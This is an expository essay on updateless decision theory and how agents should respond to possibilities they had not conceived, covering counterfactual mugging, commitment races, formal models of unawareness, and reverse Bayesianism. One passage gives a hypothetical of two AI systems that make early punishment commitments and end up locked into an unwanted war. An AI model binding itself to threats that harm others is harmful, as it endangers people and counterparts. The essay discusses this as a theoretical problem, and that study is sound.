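# Commitment and Unawareness: How Updateless Agents Should Respond to Possibilities They Had Not Conceived

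## Updateless choice, commitment and the limits of a prior

In decision theory, an updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from its starting beliefs and carries it out, even after it learns which situation it is in. Most people instead take in what they learn and then choose whatever looks best in light of it, as most theories of rational choice recommend. Updateless agents have an advantage when dealing with anyone who can predict their actions, because they keep to a plan even when doing so hurts them. Their weakness is that any real agent, whether a person or a computer program, can plan only for possibilities it has thought of. The question is what an updateless agent should do if, after settling on a plan, it thinks of a possibility that would have led it to choose a different one.

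### Priors and policies

Take a tenant who is deciding whether to go on renting or to buy a flat, a case that Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with limited awareness, return to several times. She does not know what her landlord will charge next year. Say she gives probability 0.5 to a higher rent, 0.3 to the same rent and 0.2 to a lower one. Those numbers are her prior, the probabilities she holds before she learns anything further. Now the landlord tells her that he will not lower the rent. She strikes out that possibility and scales up the other two until they again sum to 1, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a higher rent and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the same rent. This operation is conditioning. In general, an agent that learns A moves its probability for B to

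P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

To choose, she also needs to know how much she values each outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of those values, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An updateful agent conditions on what it has observed and then compares acts by their expected utility. An updateless agent compares policies by their expected utility under the prior. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation the agent might face, such as "buy if the landlord rules out a cut, otherwise rent".

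For the tenant, following the policy that is best by her prior leads to the same action after each piece of news as conditioning on that news. The two methods lead to different actions when something in the world depends on what the agent *would* do in a situation that may never arise.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $1,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. (Nesov's prize was $10,000, but the smaller amount doesn't change the structure.) The coin has landed tails, the game will never recur, and Omega asks for the money.

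An updateful agent conditions on tails. Heads now has probability zero, paying costs 100 and brings in nothing, and so the agent refuses. Before the toss the sums look different:

- a policy of paying: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 1,000 = 450
- a policy of refusing: 0

An agent that could bind itself before the toss would therefore do so. According to the reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, this is true under both leading decision theories, causal decision theory (which judges an act by what it brings about) and evidential decision theory (which judges an act by what it is evidence for). Followers of either theory refuse to pay when Omega asks after the toss, but would have agreed to pay if Omega had asked beforehand. Decision theorists call this conflict between an agent's earlier and later judgements dynamic inconsistency. An updateless agent avoids it and pays without having bound itself,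 because paying on tails is part of the policy that is best by its prior.

Nesov granted that paying seems absurd from the agent's position, since the coin has landed and nobody is ever going to hand over the prize. Several readers replied under his post that anyone who might face such an offer should want to be the kind of agent that pays, which means paying when tails comes up. A critic can agree that one should want to be that kind of agent and still deny that this makes the payment itself rational. The example shows that the updateful answer costs 450 dollars, but it does not settle that dispute.

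Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, turned the idea into a decision procedure. He treats the agent as a program that takes its memories and perceptions as input and returns an act as output. Omega's prediction depends on what that program would return if asked to pay, so the program's output for that input determines both what the agent does when asked and what Omega predicts. Dai's procedure picks the output with the best consequences over all the worlds the agent cares about, and it never sets the weight of any of them to zero. The agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the program has to state the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn is red, where the urn starts with five red and five white balls. The best policy is to state, at each draw, the share of red among the remaining balls, which is also the answer conditioning gives.

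All of this depends heavily on the prior, as the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging* shows. One reader invented No-mega, a being that gives the prize to agents who would have *refused* Omega. Let q be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is then worth 450(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000q, so paying is better as long as q is below 9/29, or about 0.31. Most people will put q well above or well below that figure and can commit accordingly. But an agent that has never thought of No-mega has no value for q, and it commits to paying because none of the possibilities it has considered counts against that policy.

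### Chicken and the commitment race

A fixed policy is also an advantage in ordinary conflicts, not just in far-fetched cases involving Omega. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. With payoffs like those in *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin 2023), a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 0, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. If both swerve, each gets a little less than 0. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other is certain to do. An old trick is therefore to throw one's steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other driver, who then has to choose between −1 and −10, and swerves.

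An agent can go first in this sense even if it acts second. Macé and colleagues consider a driver, Alice, whose opponent moves before her but predicts her policy perfectly. If her policy is to swerve on seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she gets −1. If her policy is to keep going whatever she sees, he swerves and she gets 0. An updateful Alice cannot carry out the better policy, because once she had seen him keep going she would swerve to avoid the worse outcome of a crash, and he knows that. An updateless Alice would keep going even then and crash, so he swerves and the crash never happens.

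The advantage creates a race to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who choose purely by consequences will give in to any commitment they learn about, and will therefore want to make their own commitments before they learn about anyone else's. Becoming updateless is a way of making many commitments at once, so they have the same reason to do it early. As a group, such agents would gain from learning more about the world and each other before they bind themselves, but they "individually benefit from committing earlier, when they don't know so much" (Kokotajlo, 2019).

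Commitment obviously ends badly in a game of Chicken if both drivers throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo gives a less obvious example that is closer to the present subject. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory, and each commits to punishing anyone who bullies it. The first treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution allows (the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains). The second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Years later they meet, each makes a demand it considers fair, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted. Macé and colleagues note that early commitments can go wrong in this way because an agent may not have conceived of the idea of fairness that its counterpart holds.

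It is still unclear how serious the race is. Kokotajlo said he was not certain that it was a big problem, but added that he had once resolved to be updateless himself and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent can escape the pressure of the race by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the scheme could keep a small clash of commitments from growing into a disaster. Haste is also only one cause of the difficulty, since an agent that takes its time will still miss some possibilities.

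### Uncertain, certain, unaware

Being unaware of a possibility is different from being uncertain about it or giving it probability zero. Under the *en passant* rule in chess, a pawn that advances two squares from its starting position and lands beside an enemy pawn can be captured by that pawn on the next move, as though it had advanced only one square. Suppose three players are about to make the two-square advance. The first knows the rule and is uncertain whether her opponent will take the pawn. The second also knows the rule, but she is sure that her opponent has never heard of it and gives the capture probability zero. The third has never heard of the rule, so she is unaware of the capture and has no opinion about it. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes the general distinction between an uncertain agent, who can conceive of an event without knowing whether it obtains,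 and an unaware agent, who does not have the event in mind at all.

The player who is certain and the player who is unaware will both push the pawn without hesitation. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, offer a simple test of whether the difference between them matters. The test is to ask each of them, "Have you considered that he might take the pawn in passing?" The question contains no information about what the opponent will do. The certain player has already considered the capture and has no reason to change her mind, but the unaware player has just learned that she overlooked a possible move, and she may well reconsider pushing the pawn.

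Schipper (2009) found a difference in choices as well. An event is null for someone if changing what she would receive in that event never changes what she chooses. For the certain player the capture is null, but its negation is not, since she would pay nearly ten dollars for a ticket worth ten if the pawn survives the next move. Schipper showed that a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null for her. No assignment of probabilities to the two can reproduce that, because the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1. Testing this on the beginner takes some care, since a ticket that mentions the capture would bring it to her attention.

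Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. This makes unawareness a broad category that includes both momentary lapses and the lack of a concept. When Icelanders built their first hydropower plant in 1904, with imported coal as an alternative, they did not consider coal's effect on the climate. They arguably chose well, even though they were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice.

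### Why conditioning does not help

It might seem that a good Bayesian, an agent that holds probabilities and revises them by conditioning, would sooner or later learn its way out of such gaps. It cannot. Suppose an agent is certain of "X or Y", and let Z be some third possibility that excludes both. All of the agent's probability lies on X and Y, so "Z and E" can have no probability above zero, whatever E is. If the agent learns some E to which it gave positive probability, then

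P(Z | E) = P(Z and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0.

Conditioning on further evidence, any number of times, gives the same result. This assumes that Z was on the agent's list with probability zero. An unaware agent is in a worse position, because Z is not on its list and the expression "P(Z and E)" has no meaning.

The tenant has not considered that her landlord might sell the flat. Her probabilities for a higher, an unchanged and a lower rent already sum to 1. If she sees a stranger measuring the rooms, she can shift probability among these three, but this cannot give any probability to a sale. If a letter then arrives to say that the flat has been sold, the news contradicts every possibility she had allowed for, so P(E) is zero and conditioning would require her to divide by zero. Steele and Stefánsson point out that the rule of conditioning normally comes with the assumption that this never happens.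 A new possibility can also cause trouble when it is compatible with the old ones. Suppose the tenant realises that interest rates may go up, which could happen at any level of rent. She now has to divide her 0.5 for a higher rent between futures with and without a rate rise, and her prior does not determine how. The space of possibilities over which she had spread her probabilities has changed, and conditioning operates only within a given space.

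Repeated surprises do not fix this by themselves. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that learns about causes and effects and replaces its beliefs when they cannot make sense of what it observes. In the basic model, the agent still acts as if the truth must be among the hypotheses it currently entertains, however often it has had to replace them. A person who has just learned of one omission can at least suspect that there are others, as Francetich and Schipper note, but she cannot say what they are.

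The gap is especially awkward for an updateless agent, because its policy is only as good as the prior it used to choose it, and it has committed to following that policy whatever happens. Suppose the agent committed to paying in the counterfactual mugging, and first thinks of No-mega as Omega is asking for the 100 dollars. It could work out what prior it should have had if it had considered No-mega, and follow whichever policy is best by that prior. Macé and colleagues call this open-minded updatelessness. It could keep to its original policy and pay. It could have started with a prior wide enough to cover every possibility, including No-mega, so that it would never encounter one it hadn't considered. Or it could try to learn from experience which prior is right, and commit itself only to the extent that it has learned the answer.

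## How economists and logicians model unawareness

Comparing these four answers requires a way to describe an agent that is unaware of a possibility and later becomes aware of it. Economists and logicians have worked on this since the 1980s and found that the usual model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness.

### The impossibility theorem

The usual model starts from a set of states, Ω, each of which settles every question that matters. An event is a set of states. For example, "the landlord sells the flat" is the set of all states in which he sells it. A partition divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell. At a given state, she knows an event E if every state in the same cell belongs to E. K(E) is the set of states at which she knows E, and ¬ means "not".

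Suppose the tenant does not know that the landlord will sell. Her cell then contains at least one state without a sale. She has the same cell at every state in it, so she does not know of the sale at any of them, and therefore she knows that she does not know. That conclusion fits a tenant who is wondering about a sale, but not one who has never thought of it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) borrows an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. It would be absurd to say that he knew he didn't know about the regulations.

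Some economists therefore gave up the partition and let the set of states an agent considers possible vary more freely. Dekel and colleagues test this idea with a story about Dr Watson. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones, so a quiet night means that nobody came. Watson understands barking and howling but draws no conclusion from silence, so on a quiet night he still considers all three cases possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder and does not know that he does not know it, which looks like unawareness. But the event "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" consists of the quiet night alone. Watson never knows that the night is quiet, and in this model he knows that he never knows it. He therefore knows something about that event, so he counts as aware of it. Watson might well suspect that he is missing something, but he should not be able to name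 what it is.

Let U(E) be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues leave the definition of U open and impose three conditions:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

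They then add necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent knows whatever is true at every state. Necessitation holds, with or without a partition, whenever knowing something means that it is true in all the states the agent considers possible.

Now suppose that at some state the tenant is unaware of E, the sale. By AU introspection she is unaware of U(E) as well. Plausibility, applied to U(E), implies that she does not know that she does not know U(E). But by KU introspection there is no state at which she knows U(E), so "she does not know U(E)" is true everywhere and is simply Ω. It follows that she does not know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. In one line:

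U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

So there is no state at which she is unaware of anything.

Dropping necessitation alone gains little. If we still assume that the agent knows whatever follows from what she knows, then knowing anything would mean knowing Ω, so an agent who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues did find a three-state model without either assumption in which the agent is unaware of some events and knows others. But at one state she is aware of an event and doesn't know a trivial truth about it, such as "if he sells, he sells". Once they required her to know such truths about everything she is aware of, an agent unaware of one thing was again unaware of everything.

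They trace the problem to the combination of two assumptions. The first is that every state completely describes the world, even though the same states also have to represent what the agent thinks might happen. The second is that a proposition is just the set of states in which it is true. Each of the two main repairs drops one of these assumptions.

### Awareness logic

The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern had already published a logic without the second assumption in 1988. They wanted to model agents who don't see all the logical consequences of what they know. At each state, their logic gives the agent a set of sentences she is aware of. She knows a sentence implicitly if it is true at every state she considers possible, and explicitly if it is also in her awareness set.

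The tenant implicitly knows that the landlord either will or will not sell, because that is true at every state. She does not know it explicitly, because she is not aware of any sentence about a sale. "The rent will go up or it won't" is also true at every state, and she knows it explicitly. The set of states in which a sentence is true therefore no longer determines whether she explicitly knows it, so the theorem does not apply.

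In the survey *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) objects that implicit knowledge makes little sense from the agent's point of view. Newton, for example, could not sensibly have said that he knew the theory of relativity but was not aware of it. Defining implicit knowledge as what the agent would know if she became aware does not fully solve this, because the event that makes her aware may also give her new information. An awareness structure is therefore best treated as an outsider's description. If the tenant saw it, she would learn that her landlord might sell.

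The definition can also credit an agent with too much knowledge. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a student who has to say in an exam whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. She has learned the theorem about exterior angles, which she needs to get the answer, but she does not have it in mind. She is aware of the sentence "the angle is 30 degrees", because it is in the question, and the sentence follows from things she knows implicitly. By Fagin and Halpern's definition, she therefore explicitly knows the answer. Kubono and Tojo avoid this by treating worlds as indistinguishable for her if they differ only in matters she is unaware of. Like the student, an agent choosing a policy can use only what it can work out from the considerations it has in mind.

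### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, drop the other assumption, that every state is a complete description. They use several state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. For an example with two propositions, let r be "the rent goes up" and s be "the landlord sells the flat".

| Space | States | What its states describe |
|---|---|---|
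| S{r,s} | (r, s), (r, ¬s), (¬r, s), (¬r, ¬s) | the rent and the sale |
| S{r} | r, ¬r | the rent only |
| S{s} | s, ¬s | the sale only |
| S∅ | one blank state | neither |

A projection maps each state in a richer space to one in a poorer space by dropping what the poorer space cannot express, so (r, s) and (r, ¬s) both project to r in S{r}. The event "the rent goes up" contains r and its two extensions, (r, s) and (r, ¬s). Its negation contains ¬r, (¬r, s) and (¬r, ¬s). The states in S{s} and S∅ belong to neither, because they don't specify whether the rent goes up.

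Suppose the true state is (r, s), and the tenant is thinking only about the rent. She considers both states in S{r}, r and ¬r, possible, so she does not know whether the rent will go up. She knows that she does not know, because she lacks this knowledge at both states. She does not know about the sale either, but that fact is itself an event about the sale, which only the six states of S{s} and S{r,s} can express. Neither r nor ¬r is among them, so she does not know that she does not know about the sale. She is therefore unaware of the sale and, by the same reasoning, of its negation.

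The impossibility proof now fails at the step that uses KU introspection. She still never knows she is unaware of a sale. But the event that she does not know this contains only the same six states, not all nine, and she fails to know that six-state event exactly when she is unaware of a sale. The chain of inclusions therefore ends in U(E) instead of the empty set, which is no contradiction. All three conditions hold, and so does necessitation for the full set of nine states.

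In these terms, S{r} is the tenant's awareness state. If the idea of a sale occurs to her, she moves up to S{r,s}, where each of her old states splits in two.

The lattice also covers what people think about each other's awareness. For example, suppose a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. At a price of $100, the owner is selling something he thinks is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer is getting something she thinks is worth $100 or $120. Well-known theorems rule out such trade between rational people who differ only in information, because each would take the other's eagerness to trade as a warning. Here, though, the owner can explain the buyer's offer by her not having thought of the lawsuit. Heifetz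 and colleagues show that such trade is compatible with rationality when people differ in awareness.

Researchers still disagree about which assumption to blame for the theorem. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so necessitation cannot be used to refute the standard model, and he proposes a revised version. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* weakens plausibility instead. It also rejects the definition that Heifetz and colleagues use, under which an agent is unaware of E if she neither knows E nor knows that she does not know it. An investor might be sure he knows that a firm is profitable when it is in fact a fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, since it isn't, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge. By the definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability,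 even though he has been thinking about it. This is a good reason to model awareness separately from knowledge when agents can be overconfident.

### Games in which players discover moves

A policy specifies what to do in every situation, so a model of commitment also has to allow awareness to change during play. In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009) define a generalized extensive-form game, which replaces the single tree of ordinary game theory with a family of trees. The largest tree contains every possible move, and the smaller ones leave out moves that some player has not thought of.

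In one of their examples two players, here Anna and Ben, each choose a concert. If both go to Bach, Anna gets 3 and Ben 1. If both go to Stravinsky, she gets 1 and he gets 3. If one goes to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert that only Anna has heard of. Ben would prefer it whatever she did, since it is worth 6 to him with her and 4 without her, while she would get 2 from joining him there. Before they choose, Anna can tell Ben about it or keep quiet:

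- Larger tree: Anna tells Ben or keeps quiet, and then they choose their concerts. If she has told him, Mozart is among the options.
- Smaller tree: Anna and Ben choose between Bach and Stravinsky. There is no earlier move.

If Anna tells him, Ben goes to Mozart, and her best reply is to go too, which gives her a payoff of 2. If she keeps quiet, she knows they are in the larger tree, but Ben believes they are in the smaller one.

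Deleting Mozart from Ben's options would give a different game. Suppose he knows about the Mozart concert but can only get there in Anna's car, and she does not lend it to him. He can infer that she has passed up a payoff of 2 and must be hoping for the 3 she would get at Bach, so he goes to Bach. If Ben has never heard of the concert, he cannot make this inference, because he does not know that Anna had anything to tell him.

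In ordinary game theory, an information set contains the positions that a player cannot tell apart. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, explain that in games with unawareness it also records what the player is aware of. In one history, Ben has heard nothing and is aware of two concerts. In the other, he has heard about Mozart and is aware of three. His full strategy has an entry for each history, but at the start he can write only the first. The formalism also requires players to expect that they will go on seeing the game as they see it now, even if they are about to discover a new move. An updateless agent's policy likewise looks complete from its first awareness state but has no entry for histories in which it is aware of more. Macé and colleagues use these games to study a driver in Chicken who thinks of a new type of opponent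 partway through.

Some standard tools carry over to games with unawareness. In ordinary games, a player with perfect recall who randomises once over whole strategies could do equally well by randomising separately at each decision. Foo and Schipper prove that this still holds, provided that players do not invent false pasts to explain how they reached their current position. Equilibrium is harder to carry over because it assumes that players know each other's strategies, perhaps from long experience, and players have no experience of moves they had never thought of. Heifetz and colleagues therefore require only that each player make the best sense they can of what the others have done. For example, when Anna tells Ben about Mozart, Ben should consider why she told him.

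### Knowing that something is missing

KU introspection prevents the tenant from knowing that she is unaware of a sale in particular. She may still know that she is unaware of something, but she needs a sentence that does not name the missing thing to express this. Halpern and Rêgo built a logic with sentences like "there is a proposition I am not aware of". According to Schipper's survey, their 2009 version did not allow an agent to be unsure whether she was aware of everything. They fixed this in 2013 by letting the available sentences vary from state to state. Walker (2014) took a simpler approach, using a built-in sentence that means "this agent is aware of everything". This approach can express less but is enough for many examples.

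Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, proves that an agent can never know that her knowledge falls short of the full set of states, assuming that whatever she knows is true and that she knows what follows from it. Let ¬K(Ω) be the event that her knowledge falls short in this way. If she knew this event at some state, it would be true there, so she would not know Ω. But Ω follows from anything she knows, so she would also know Ω, which is a contradiction. When she learns something new, she also learns that her knowledge fell short before, but by the same proof she cannot know that it still does. The result covers only knowledge of the event ¬K(Ω). Halpern and Rêgo's agents can know a separate sentence expressing their own unawareness, and an agent can also believe that she is missing something, since beliefs don't have to be true.

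She can even put a number on it. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers someone who meets one object after another and cannot describe the new ones in advance. She can still form beliefs about whether the next one will be new. Suppose she has met T objects of k different kinds, and n of them were of some particular kind. In the main model he studies,

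P(next is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

P(next is of that kind) = (n − α) / (T + θ).

A higher θ means she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means past novelties raise her expectation of further ones by more. Say the landlord has written nine letters about four different matters, and take α = ½ and θ = 1. The chance that his next letter raises a new matter is (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3, and the chance that it concerns a matter he has raised three times is 2.5/10 = 0.25. The model also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, the rule that becoming aware of something new leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. But the formula suits situations that repeat in much the same way, and it doesn't predict what the new matter will be or how much it will cost her. An agent that uses the formula has a reason to be cautious about committing, but cannot work out which policy the missing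 possibility would favour.

A similar placeholder appears in work on communication between agents with different concepts, or between an agent's earlier and later selves. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, imagine a trader who thinks oil prices cannot fall below zero, though they briefly did early in the Covid pandemic. A colleague who allows for negative prices speaks of "a price below $30". No sentence in the trader's language is broad enough to cover what the colleague means. The closest translation is an event that includes everything the trader can conceive of and possibly more. She cannot divide this event into parts, and it may have no negation.

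### Detecting unawareness from choices

By the choice test from the chess example, a person is unaware of an event when both it and its negation are null for her, but naming the event in a ticket would spoil the test by making her aware of it. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) handles this formally by treating an act as a label, such as "buy the firm", that the person understands only as far as her awareness allows. Each act has a payoff at every state of every space in the lattice.

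The tenant's lease might have fine print she doesn't read. One version pays her $1,000 if the landlord sells, and another pays her $1,000 if he doesn't. A tenant who has considered a sale and is certain it won't happen would pay extra for the second version, but not the first, if she learned the terms. The unaware tenant pays the same for both, because the states she considers possible don't specify whether the landlord sells, and only the payoffs at those states affect her choice. In practice, the observer would still have to change the terms without her noticing. Economists have also looked for signs that people suspect gaps in their own awareness, for example in their choices between menus of options (Piermont 2017).

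Someone who is unaware of a possibility may also respond to advice differently from someone who gives it probability zero. In another example from Heifetz and colleagues' work on games, the world is in condition 0 or condition 1, and a decision maker must choose the policy that matches it. An expert sees the condition and recommends "0" or "1". Both lose 1 if the policy does not match, and the expert loses another 10 for a false recommendation. The decision maker expects condition 0 but hears "1". If she had considered condition 1 and given it probability zero, she now sees that only condition 1 explains the advice, and she switches to policy 1. If she had never conceived of condition 1, nothing she can think of explains the advice, so she concludes that the expert acted irrationally and keeps to policy 0. The surprise might prompt her to think of a new condition, but not necessarily condition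 1. She might imagine one in which the expert is honest but has interests opposed to hers, and so keep to policy 0.

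## How beliefs should change when a new possibility comes into view

When it occurs to the tenant that her landlord might sell the flat, she has to give the sale some probability and take it from the possibilities she already had in mind. Conditioning provides no rule for this. The proposal economists and philosophers have discussed most is to take the same fraction from each old possibility.

### Keeping the old ratios

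Suppose she gives a probability of 0.6 to a higher rent and 0.4 to an unchanged one, and a sale would rule out both because she would have to leave. If she gives the sale 0.25, 0.75 remains for the other two. She reduces each to three quarters of its earlier probability, so the higher rent goes from 0.6 to 0.45 and the unchanged rent from 0.4 to 0.30. The higher rent is still one and a half times as likely as the unchanged one.

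The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that came out in a journal in 2013, proposed this as a general rule. Let P stand for the agent's probabilities before her awareness grows and P⁺ for her probabilities afterwards. For any two possibilities A and B that she had already conceived of and given some positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

The name reflects the fact that conditioning reverses the change. If the tenant later learns that there will be no sale, conditioning gives 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 and 0.30/0.75 = 0.4, the probabilities she started with.

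Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model a state specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts with two possible consequences each make four states. At every level of awareness, the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory:

- Order: she can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
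- Independence: mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking.
- Monotonicity: a better prize in an event she considers possible makes an act better.
- Nontriviality: she is not indifferent between all acts.

A further axiom, awareness consistency, requires that if two acts have the same results as each other in every newly discovered state, she ranks them as she did before the discovery. The original paper also assumed that her ranking of lotteries with known odds stays the same, but Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), who generalise the earlier work in *Reverse Bayesianism*, note that two other economists have since shown this assumption to be redundant.

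Awareness consistency fixes the ratio of the two probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a tenant who cares only about expected money is indifferent between a ticket that pays $200 if the rent rises and one that pays $300 if it stays the same, since each is worth $120. Neither ticket pays anything if the landlord sells, so the axiom requires her to remain indifferent once she has thought of a sale. This means 200 × P⁺(higher) must equal 300 × P⁺(same), which holds only if the two probabilities are still in the ratio 3 to 2.

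This argument doesn't determine what probability she should give the sale itself. If she gives it 0.01, the old possibilities get 0.594 and 0.396, and if she gives it 0.9, they get 0.06 and 0.04. Both satisfy the rule. Karni and Vierø acknowledged in 2013 that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events in the expanded state space". An agent's choice of policy often depends on that probability. Someone who first thinks of No-mega in the middle of the counterfactual mugging can keep heads and tails equally likely, as the rule requires, and still not know whether to pay. That depends on whether No-mega's probability is above or below 9/29.

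Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, fill part of the gap. Suppose a regulator has to choose between fracking for gas and importing liquefied gas. She gives probability 0.4 to the imports causing serious damage and 0.6 to their being harmless, and it has not occurred to her that fracking could do any damage. She then learns that it can, with probability 0.25. The ratio rule gives 0.45 to the old state in which both options are harmless and 0.30 to the old state in which only the imports do damage. It does not determine how to divide the remaining 0.25 between two new states, one in which only fracking does damage and one in which both options do. Act independence is the assumption that the outcome of one act is statistically independent of the outcomes of the others. Under this assumption, the state in which only fracking does damage gets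 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the state in which both do gets 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10.

The regulator still needs the figure of 0.25, which Chakravarty and colleagues assume she learns in making the discovery. Independence also has to be plausible in each case. They consider it likely for fracking and gas imports, but not for the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex, since both risks depend on how common the virus is.

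Some discoveries rule out an old possibility as well as adding a new one. Karni and colleagues describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will be back next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will certainly miss next month, and he may never compete again. The probability that the drug gets him back next month falls from 0.5 to zero, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two old states cannot stay the same. Karni and colleagues therefore keep the ratios only among old states that are still possible. The athlete has only one such state, so their rule leaves his new probabilities entirely open.

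### Adding a possibility and splitting one

The sale of the flat adds a possibility to the tenant's list, a kind of awareness growth that philosophers call expansion. In refinement, the agent instead splits possibilities she already had. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the difference with someone wondering what film her local cinema is showing. She thinks it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which makes four possibilities. If she realises that it might be a drama, her list expands to six. If she realises instead that the language might be easy or hard to follow, each of the four splits in two. One can also describe an expansion as the refinement of a catch-all, the proposition that none of the possibilities the agent has conceived of is true.

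In a pure refinement the ratio rule is much stricter. The old possibilities still cover everything, so their probabilities must still sum to 1, and keeping their ratios means keeping every probability unchanged. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, takes an example from the philosopher Richard Bradley, who defends the rule for both kinds of growth. Someone gives cold and cloudy weather tomorrow a probability of 0.2, then realizes that the air might also be humid. In Bradley's view, she should keep the 0.2 and decide only how to divide it between humid and dry. He argues that having described the possibilities too coarsely gives her no reason to change their probabilities.

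### New possibilities that favour an old one

Steele and Stefánsson reply that a new possibility can be relevant to a comparison between old ones. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then raises a possibility he had not considered, that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday.

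Suppose he first gave 0.8 to an affair and 0.2 to an innocent friendship. He now gives 0.5 to the party and halves the other two, leaving 0.4 for an affair and 0.1 for a friendly visit with no party. But people who plan a party together are friends too, so the probability that the two are just friends is now 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The ratio of affair to friendship has gone from 4:1 to 2:3, which breaks the rule, though he has done nothing unreasonable. Steele and Stefánsson find the same pattern in the history of physics. Physicists could already consider the proposition that the measured speed of light does not depend on how fast the observer is moving, and they became more confident in it once they had heard of special relativity and accepted it.

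A defender of the rule has a good answer to the case of the party. An affair and a friendly visit with no party are still in the ratio 4 to 1, and the total for friendship has risen only because the new possibility is one form of friendship. Steele and Stefánsson formulate the principle behind this answer and call it Awareness Rigidity. Let T be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is true, which here means that there is no party. Then, for every old proposition A,

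P⁺(A | T) = P(A).

Karni and Vierø's own version is not refuted either, because it compares only complete states that exclude one another. Steele and Stefánsson allow that it may be right for such states.

Refinement is harder to defend. Suppose the film-goer gives a thriller and a comedy 0.5 each before it occurs to her that the language might be easy or hard. She knows that the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so she gives 0.8 to easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, and gives a thriller 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Her new probability for a thriller is

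0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

This time T covers every possibility, because the film must still be one of the original four kinds. Awareness Rigidity therefore requires the probability of a thriller to stay at 0.5, as the ratio rule does. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that neither principle holds in general, though they leave open whether Awareness Rigidity can fail in an expansion.

One might object that the film-goer is correcting a mistake, since she already knew about the owner and could have inferred that he would choose something undemanding. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had most of what she needed for this inference, but had never thought of language as something that can make a film demanding. Another defence divides the change into two steps. She first becomes aware of the difficulty of the language and keeps her old ratios, and then revises them. Steele and Stefánsson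 reject this as artificial, because nothing happens to prompt the second step.

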